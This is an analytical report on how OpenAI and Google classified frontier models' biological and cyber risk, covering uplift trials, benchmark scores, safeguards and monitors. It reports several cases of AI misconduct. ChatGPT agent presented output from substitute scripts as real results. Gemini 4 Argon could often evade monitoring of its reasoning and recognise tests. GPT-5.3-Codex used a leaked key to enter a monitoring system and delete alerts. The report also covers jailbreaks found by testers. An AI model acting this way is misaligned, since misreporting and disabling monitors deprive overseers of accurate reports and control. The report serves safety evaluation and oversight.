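In cybersecurity, OpenAI found ChatGPT agent comparable to o3 and concluded that the agent was below High. It also found the two models comparable on most biology tests, but treated the agent as High in biology because it thought o3 was already close to that threshold.

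### What outside testers and experts found

The strongest evidence of an increase came from people who used the system for longer tasks. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested the helpful-only version and found it about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little searching, and better on tasks where it could gather and combine many sources. They thought this ability gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

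SecureBio's clearest numerical result came from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that very few scientists can answer. SecureBio chose ten that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is small, and if o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right in about one run in twenty. SecureBio also chose the questions to test whether the agent could answer what o3 could not, so the gap is weak evidence of how the models differ on biology in general.

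On other sets, the agent did no better than o3. Both answered SecureBio's easy virology questions and failed the 15 hard ones. The agent scored below o3 on two further sets, but those scores may understate what it could do, because its behaviour had apparently changed during testing. It had begun to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, without its usual long chains of searching and computing.

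SecureBio also gave it three tasks that required tools. It did one nearly perfectly and partly succeeded at another, where it avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On the third, it could not run the required software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real results. Two virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the system. They reported that it cited obscure publications more accurately than earlier models and could handle several connected requests at once.

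OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. Its answers to questions approached the level of a subject matter expert, but it did worse on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches. The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers from other fields with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

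Whether these findings support the designation depends partly on who counts as a novice. Graduate students with laboratory experience have at least the "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition, and the experts thought these students would benefit most. But "novice" suggests someone closer to an inexperienced user, and the experts expected such users to still face serious obstacles. However, they added that the real threat came from a resourceful novice willing to persist.

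Another group of experts, from the company Signature Science, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats, a capability relevant to the Critical threshold. They rated none of its conversations Critical and found no significant uplift over existing resources.

### The novice trial

OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biology. After piloting the method on experienced red-teamers without biosafety backgrounds, it worked with a contractor to recruit people trained in other scientific and technical fields. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, one on the toxin abrin and one on anthrax. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. For one quiz, participants could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and for the other they could use ChatGPT agent.

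| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. Dividing the scores, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, gives an uplift of 1.13 on abrin and 0.98 on anthrax. Both uplifts are far below the 2.53 that Anthropic measured, although the tasks in the two trials were very different.

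OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, not whether there was any uplift at all, and reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These high p-values mean that the data gave no sign of an effect that large.

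The published figures support this reading. Converting the confidence intervals back into standard deviations gives an effect size (d) of about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax. Testing whether those effects exceed 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.94 and 0.997, close to the ones OpenAI reported. An ordinary two-sided test against zero gives about 0.21 and 0.89. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but the reported p-values do not show this.

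Failing to show that an effect is large does not show that it is small. However, the p-values of two opposite one-sided tests add up to 1, so a test for an effect below 0.6 would give a p-value of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the system did not have a large effect in this setting, though the evidence for abrin is borderline.

Smaller effects remain possible. The 95% interval for the difference in average scores is about −3 to +15 points for abrin and −13 to +11 points for anthrax. A trial needs about 44 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.6, and OpenAI had roughly that many. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 175 per group.

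### Why the trial did not settle the question

The participants used a pre-release version of the product with early safeguards in place, so even a larger trial of this kind could not have shown that the model was below High. OpenAI ran the trial to see whether a novice could readily get dangerous help from the product, but the High threshold concerns what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

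The quiz also lasted an hour, whereas OpenAI expected a real attempt to require persistent use over weeks or months. Someone who gains little in an hour might gain much more from repeated troubleshooting. If search engines improved between 2021 and 2025, the comparison with 2025 search engines is stricter than the framework's comparison with 2021 tools.

OpenAI used the trial result to argue that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous information piece by piece from harmless-looking answers. It did not treat the result as evidence about the model's capability. Testing the product with its safeguards on was appropriate for that purpose, though the limits on time and sample size still apply.

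The designation therefore rested mainly on the trend and the judgements of outside experts. Under its framework, OpenAI could have ordered more research and left the model's status open, but it would then have had to decide whether to release the system without the High safeguards. The published evidence that the model could help a novice was weak, but so was the evidence that it could not, because the only trial with novices had not tested the model without safeguards.

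### The safeguards

OpenAI trained the model to refuse any request for help with a weapon and to withhold detailed practical help on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. It also added two layers of automated monitoring to all of the agent's traffic, covering user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. A fast classifier flags content related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer is safe to show.

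OpenAI chose to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accept more false alarms. In testing, the first classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous, so about a third of its alarms would have blocked acceptable answers. The set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor's rates do not describe ordinary use.

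In addition to the monitors, OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people seeking help with a biological threat, and it could report extreme cases to the police. It started a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks and a process for fixing them quickly. It was also building a programme to give vetted biology researchers a less restricted version. These measures covered experts seeking help with known threats as well as novices, although the High threshold concerns only help to novices.

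Testers found weaknesses before the launch. Sixteen people with biosafety-related doctorates submitted 179 conversations for review, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the cause or judged the content permissible on review. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and got past some but not all of its defences. It warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure, but judged the system more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

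The claims about security are much harder to check. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model requires security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, as well as protections against misuse. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described its security in two short paragraphs listing access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. It gave no test results and did not explicitly claim that the controls met the High standard. It said it had activated "the associated safeguards", which may or may not include security. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it at least published the number of new controls and the share of its staff working on security.

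### Statements by OpenAI staff and outside reactions

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media, writing that "the risk is very real" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). He thought that in 2024 models might have provided only information people could find by searching, but that this was no longer true. He admitted that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

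Barak also said that materials are easier to obtain for a biological weapon than for a nuclear one, so security depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. He believed that, without safeguards, the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge. This fits the findings of OpenAI's experts, but leaves open how far a lack of laboratory skills would still hold a novice back. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated that the company had no definitive evidence but had activated the safeguards anyway.

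Press coverage did not convey all of this uncertainty. Nolan wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although she also reported the statements by Barak and Gu that OpenAI did not know this. Precautionary and confirmed designations are easy to confuse because they use the same label.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, approved of the decision. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers. She was less certain about the safeguards, which nobody outside the company had yet seen working in practice. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for the less restricted version, and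 how quickly it would notice and stop a malicious user.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about definitive evidence and a precautionary approach word for word.

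But later in the document, OpenAI gave a different explanation. For ChatGPT agent, it had argued that small improvements might together have carried the model across the threshold. It now wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the capability, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". This was closer to Anthropic's decision after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to prepare protections for its next model in advance. Because the reason for the designation was what later versions might do, no test of the current model could have shown it to be unnecessary.

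The new tests showed little progress beyond o3. OpenAI ran its four question sets again, with a harder version of the virology questions. o3 remained the best model on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent remained the best at troubleshooting published protocols. OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and were not available online. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert among the 12 it tested. gpt-5-thinking got the highest score of any model, one percentage point above o3.

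SecureBio again tested the model independently, and published scores for both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | – |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
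| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The two models were roughly level, and both were well above the human experts. SecureBio reached the same conclusion from its tasks with tools and its longer design tasks. The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975, 0.579, 0.15 and 0.825 on these tasks, and the helpful-only o3 scored 1.000, 0.493, 0.22 and 0.830.

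The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the ordinary version on four of the five question sets, by almost 11 percentage points on human pathogens. The helpful-only scores therefore did not show the most the model could do, which is what the method is meant to measure. The two versions were dated almost two weeks apart, and changes to the model may account for part of the gap.

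OpenAI did not repeat the novice trial for GPT-5. It again cited the ChatGPT agent trial as evidence that novices could not gain significant uplift by collecting information bit by bit, although the participants had used a different system. The biology tests listed in GPT-5's card also included no equivalent of the sessions with seven experts, which had provided some of the best evidence for the earlier designation. The card added more measurements of the model's knowledge, but no direct test of whether the model could help a novice.

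There was more new evidence about the safeguards, partly because developers could now build their own products on a model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers tell their users apart, so that OpenAI could block one malicious user without cutting off a whole product. It also hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through developer access. They reported 46 in about 380 hours. OpenAI considered three of these specific enough to be of practical use for weapons development, and wrote that its monitor would have blocked those three.

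For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent and did not repeat their accuracy tests. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the results. The company expected that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

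## Google's alert thresholds, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI used a precautionary designation for GPT-5 to prepare for models it had not yet built. Google DeepMind uses a separate alert threshold for this purpose, set below each Critical Capability Level. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google usually adds safeguards while it determines whether the model has reached the level itself.

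### How Google sets an alert and responds to it

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force when the Gemini 2.5 models came out, called for regular "early warning evaluations" of the company's most powerful models and an alert threshold for those evaluations.

An alert has to go off before a model reaches the capability level, so the score that triggers it should depend on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. Suppose a model reached the level by solving 80% of a test, and a new model could double its predecessor's score. The alert would have to be set at 40% or lower, because a model that scored 41% without triggering it might have a successor that scored 82%. Google does not state its alert scores in the text of its reports on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders cannot make this calculation for the real tests.

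To design its "key skills" test for cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into seven phases, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. The test covers four skills the attacks required: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. A high score suggests that a model could make such attacks cheaper, but no formula converts the score into a saving. Cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the level.

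Google's framework has no rule for inconclusive assessments, but Google DeepMind described one in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The company leaves a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it still cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. A model can therefore be below the alert threshold, past the alert threshold but below the CCL, possibly at the CCL, or at the CCL.

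### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to cross the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google defined this level at the time as help with high-impact attacks that cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. The AI Agent Index, an outside record of AI systems and their safety testing, reports that Google concluded 2.5 Pro had not reached the level. In response to the alert, Google applied mitigations and began testing more often.

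The public had little chance to follow this at the time, because Google had released the model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Google published a six-page model card some weeks after the release, and the policy expert Kevin Bankston called its safety information "meager", according to Fortune. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report.

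### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the weapons level

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, triggered Google's first alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The alert concerned CBRN Uplift Level 1, the ability to significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

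The evidence for this alert was mostly expert opinion. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice set Google reported, but Google treats these questions as testing knowledge that an attacker needs but that is not enough by itself. On open-ended questions, Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than its predecessors, and some were potentially actionable, but it did not consistently get through all the key steps.

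Eight internal and seven external experts then tried out specific attack scenarios. Google asked them how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the attacker's chances without the model varied, but they judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind wrote that this exercise and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for declaring the alert. An alert in this domain therefore depends partly on expert judgment rather than only on a score, and a different panel might have come to a different view.

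Google wrote in its table of results that it needed more evaluation to determine whether Deep Think had reached the level itself, and in the section on mitigations that "we cannot rule out" that it had. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the model "has crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and "may have reached" the alert threshold. This reversed Google's position, which was that the model had reached the alert threshold and might have reached the level.

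Google acknowledged that it ran no open-ended tests of chemical knowledge itself and left chemistry to outside testers, whose results were still interim. Those testers found better planning than before, but also errors that only an expert would notice. Google also acknowledged that the tested version differed slightly from the released one, but did not think this mattered. It withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

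As a precaution, Google released Deep Think with safeguards for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Filters and training blocked dangerous answers, and rate limits slowed anyone trying to extract information in bulk. An automated system flagged suspicious conversations for human reviewers, who could have the users' accounts disabled. Google reasoned that building such a weapon takes many exchanges over a long time, which would give it many chances to catch a determined user. Its protection of the model's weights already matched the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND, which its framework required for CBRN Uplift Level 1.

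Before the launch, Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case based on these safeguards. Google did not publish the safety case, and the card gives no figures for how often the safeguards failed.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the revised levels

In September 2025, Google published the third version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also began giving more weight in its risk assessments to the additional real-world harm to expect from a model, and less to the model's abilities in isolation. Its first report under these rules, in November, covered Gemini 3 Pro.

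| Level | Definition for Deep Think, August 2025 | Definition for Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Significant help for a low-resourced actor, substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift for low to medium resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

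In the same report, Google DeepMind wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the weapons level, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe the analysis. The report came out about three and a half months after the model card.

Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert for weapons. This is surprising, because the new model was at least as knowledgeable as Deep Think. It scored about the same on a virology test and higher on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, especially on the questions about cloning DNA. Google attributed the result to its revised framework, which it considered "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It did not report whether Deep Think would have reached the new alert, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the new definition and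 how much from the new model's test results.

Experts who tried to get the model's help with attack scenarios reported minimal uplift over the web in all four weapons domains, mostly time saved. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks thought the model might save technically trained users time but gave less trained users "minimal and sometimes negative utility". Other testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

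Google also had early results from the kind of laboratory study that Ho and Berg had called for. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices worked on a biological threat scenario in a real laboratory, some with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. Google did not mention Deep Think, the model whose status had been in doubt. Google DeepMind counted the trial among the results that showed no evidence of severe uplift, but published no figures from it.

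Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's cybersecurity test, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models, and again passed the alert threshold. It had found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them without it and counted them to be cautious.

Google considers a challenge solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so the score depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, so the newer model's lead does not come from extra attempts. But Gemini 3 Pro had longer runs and better tools, including web search, and Google warned that this prevented a strict comparison.

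Once a model has solved 11 of 12 challenges, the test can measure little further improvement. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was still below the level.

Solving none of the 13 challenges is reasonable evidence that the model could not carry out an attack alone, although 13 is a small sample. If the challenges were a random draw from similar ones, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%. The result is weaker evidence about the level itself, which concerns help to attackers. A skilled person could take over at the stage where the model got stuck, and a test that records only complete attacks does not count the stages before that. Google had recognised a related problem in Deep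 Think's card, where it wrote that its older tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1 because they missed some phases of an attack. The new challenges widened coverage to seven key types of attack.

Google had found the model below both levels and below the weapons alert, but it kept its safeguards in both domains. It wrote only that the launch had gone through its "internal decision making processes". It did not name the outside testers. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter objected that known testers could have confirmed Google's account. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

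Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It also passed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the capability level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's document.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and initially limited it to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also giving the US government early access under a voluntary process, and that paying developers and subscribers would get access next. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the current model card 13 October. Google also published a separate 217-page safety report.

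In the summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company described "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. It wrote that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It named three:

- Cyber Uplift Level 1, for significant help to people pursuing high-impact cyberattacks;
- CBRN Uplift Level 1, but only for biological information;
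- the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, for the potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

The word "approaching" makes the finding ambiguous. Google more likely meant that Argon might be at or very near the levels, since Gemini models had been in the cyber warning zone since spring 2025 and Argon was much more capable than those models. Read literally, the finding means that Google was unsure whether Argon had entered the warning zone, because its early warning tests check whether a model is approaching a level. Zvi, who reviewed the report, took the finding to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds.

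The third threshold has a similar difficulty, because the level itself is defined by uncertainty. Under the 2025 framework, a model reached the first level for stealth when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A developer that cannot rule out approaching this level is therefore unsure both whether the model will soon reach it and what reaching it would mean for human control. Google tested for the level with puzzles, such as one where a model playing a customer support agent can do better by breaking rules without getting caught. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth puzzles and 3 of 11 on situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances), and Google judged it below the level.

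Stealth tests are also easier to defeat than most, because a model that realises it is being tested may behave differently. Google had found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised an artificial environment, but none in which it deliberately underperformed. According to Zvi, Argon was much more aware of being tested, and it was unclear how much this affected the results. He also reported that Argon's written reasoning was readable by default, but that Argon could often evade monitoring of it when it had a motive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks.

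On automated AI research, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own work. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Google's mitigations for Argon included filtering its training data, screening conversations with several kinds of classifier, monitoring accounts after launch, and watching the model's reasoning and actions when it works as an agent. A dedicated team responds to alarms from this agent monitoring. Google said it avoids training against these monitors because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Zvi wanted more detail on the safeguards, but Google kept the details vague to protect trade secrets.

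Google gives trusted defenders and its own teams a version without the cyber safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The finding about the "unmitigated" model therefore describes something close to the version they use. The main protection against cyber misuse by these users is Google's choice of whom to trust with access.

### How an alert differs from "cannot rule out"

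| Model | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Past the alert, below the level | Below the alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Past the alert, below the level | Past the alert; Google could not rule out the level until a later analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Past the alert, below the level | Below the alert, under the new definition |
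| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level, for biology |

If Google reports that a model is past the alert threshold but below the critical capability level, readers have some idea of where the model stands, because the report gives both a lower and an upper limit on its capability. A "cannot rule out" determination gives no lower limit.

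But a model can improve a lot between the alert threshold and the critical capability level. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest cyber challenges in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November, yet Google described both as past the alert threshold and below the critical capability level. Those verdicts reflected almost none of the increase, and the useful information came from the scores and the 13 harder challenges.

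The amount of warning also varied by domain. In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert about 18 months before Google published its doubts about Argon. In the weapons domain there was no warning period, because Deep Think, the first model to pass the alert, was also one for which Google could not rule out the capability level. Google could then only make a precautionary designation or delay the release.

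Readers can sometimes estimate an undisclosed alert threshold from published scores. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a carefully written human solution, Deep Think averaged 0.96 and did not reach the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the 2.5 models on most tasks and twice as well on two, yet Google called its overall score "substantially below the alert threshold". The threshold is therefore probably well above 1, so a model could match the human solutions on average without triggering the alert. Google has a reason to set it high, since these tasks are narrower and better defined than real research, but it did not explain how it chose the number.

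Zvi approved of the Argon report's length but found its table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing" and often could not tell what the scores meant. He also thought Google had switched between two older Gemini models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. He argued that all three major developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge take the purpose of the rules seriously. He considered the decisions so far reasonable, but added that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

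## GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cybersecurity, February 2026

OpenAI's models approached its High threshold in cybersecurity during the second half of 2025. The Codex models, which OpenAI trains to write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, came closest. OpenAI placed two of them below High in November and December. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

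### The threshold and its three tests

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. At this level, OpenAI worries about a large increase in familiar kinds of attack, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical threshold concerns attacks of a new kind.

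OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm in either of these ways and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill.

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which the model must exploit a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI runs each one 16 times and scores the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.
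- CVE-Bench is a public set of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, without showing the model the source code or describing the flaw. It scores single attempts, because this test is meant to measure consistency.
- Cyber Range is OpenAI's own set of simulated networks, in which the model must plan and carry out an attack of many steps. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

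OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the limits of all three tests. The puzzles follow scripted paths and involve no realistic campaign. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less for aggregate risk than those in operating systems. The simulated networks have no active defenders and less clutter than a real network, so the right path is easier to find. OpenAI therefore considers success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High and calls the pass marks "canary thresholds", since a model that passes every test may still be below High.

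### Two models below the threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described the model as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain" but below High, and OpenAI expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". The model did not reach the target scores for the puzzles or for consistency on CVE-Bench.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High classification, but asked OpenAI to make the tests harder, speed up work on safeguards, and check that outside testers were getting the most out of its models. It also suggested looking for ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the two in the framework, which matters because the usefulness of the three tests depends on the list of harms they are based on.

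The concern about outside testers arose because one tester's results differed from OpenAI's. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models on cyberattack challenges, found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement, which it attributed mostly to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Irregular had not had time to make full use of compaction.

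In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, but it did not change how it classified models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published when it released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, repeated the verdict of "very capable" but below High almost word for word.

GPT-5.2-Codex had the best results so far on the puzzles and did slightly better on CVE-Bench, but it still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for consistency. OpenAI kept it below High solely because it was not reliable enough, reasoning that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with large-scale attacks.

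### What changed with GPT-5.3-Codex

Seven weeks later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November | GPT-5.2-Codex, December | GPT-5.3-Codex, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in cybersecurity | "Very capable", below High | "Very capable", below High | Treated as High |
| Professional puzzles | Below the mark | Best result so far | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
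| CVE-Bench | Below the mark | 87%, below the mark | 90%, passed |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios used in December | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios used in February | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

OpenAI's written account does not give its pass marks, so outsiders have to infer which result decided the designation. It cannot have been the puzzles, because the two latest models did equally well on them. In December, OpenAI had attributed the shortfall to consistency, which CVE-Bench measures, and that score rose by only three percentage points. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. If consistency was the only obstacle in December, the pass mark probably lies between 87% and 90%, and the model's status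 changed because of a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a real change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved three scenarios that neither earlier Codex model had solved. In one, it had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and then exploit it. Earlier models had done this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, it had to control a compromised machine over an unreliable connection, which takes a lot of trial and error. In the third, it found a flaw in a network service by probing it, although OpenAI had expected models to need web access to learn about the flaw.

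The lead over GPT-5.2-Codex is probably larger than the table suggests. One of that model's eight passes came through an unintended shortcut, which OpenAI closed before testing GPT-5.3-Codex. The same scenario, called Leaked Token, is one of the three the newer model failed. (In its discussion of the results, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving Leaked Token, but its own table shows a failure.)

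A pass on Cyber Range does not show consistency, though, because one success is enough, as in Google's cyber challenges.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found weaknesses in the tests. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it had triggered too many alerts to finish the task. It found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. OpenAI described this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Because the task was to evade defences, the episode is weak evidence about whether the model would do this unprompted, but it shows that the model could sometimes disable the monitoring around it.

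Irregular's results are less alarming. It reran its challenges on two older models for comparison.

| Irregular's challenges, average success | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did as well as GPT-5.3-Codex or better in every category. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex solved any of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different software, where it sometimes gave up or asked for hints and had to be restarted. Scores for the same model also varied. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on a selection of medium and hard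 network attack challenges.

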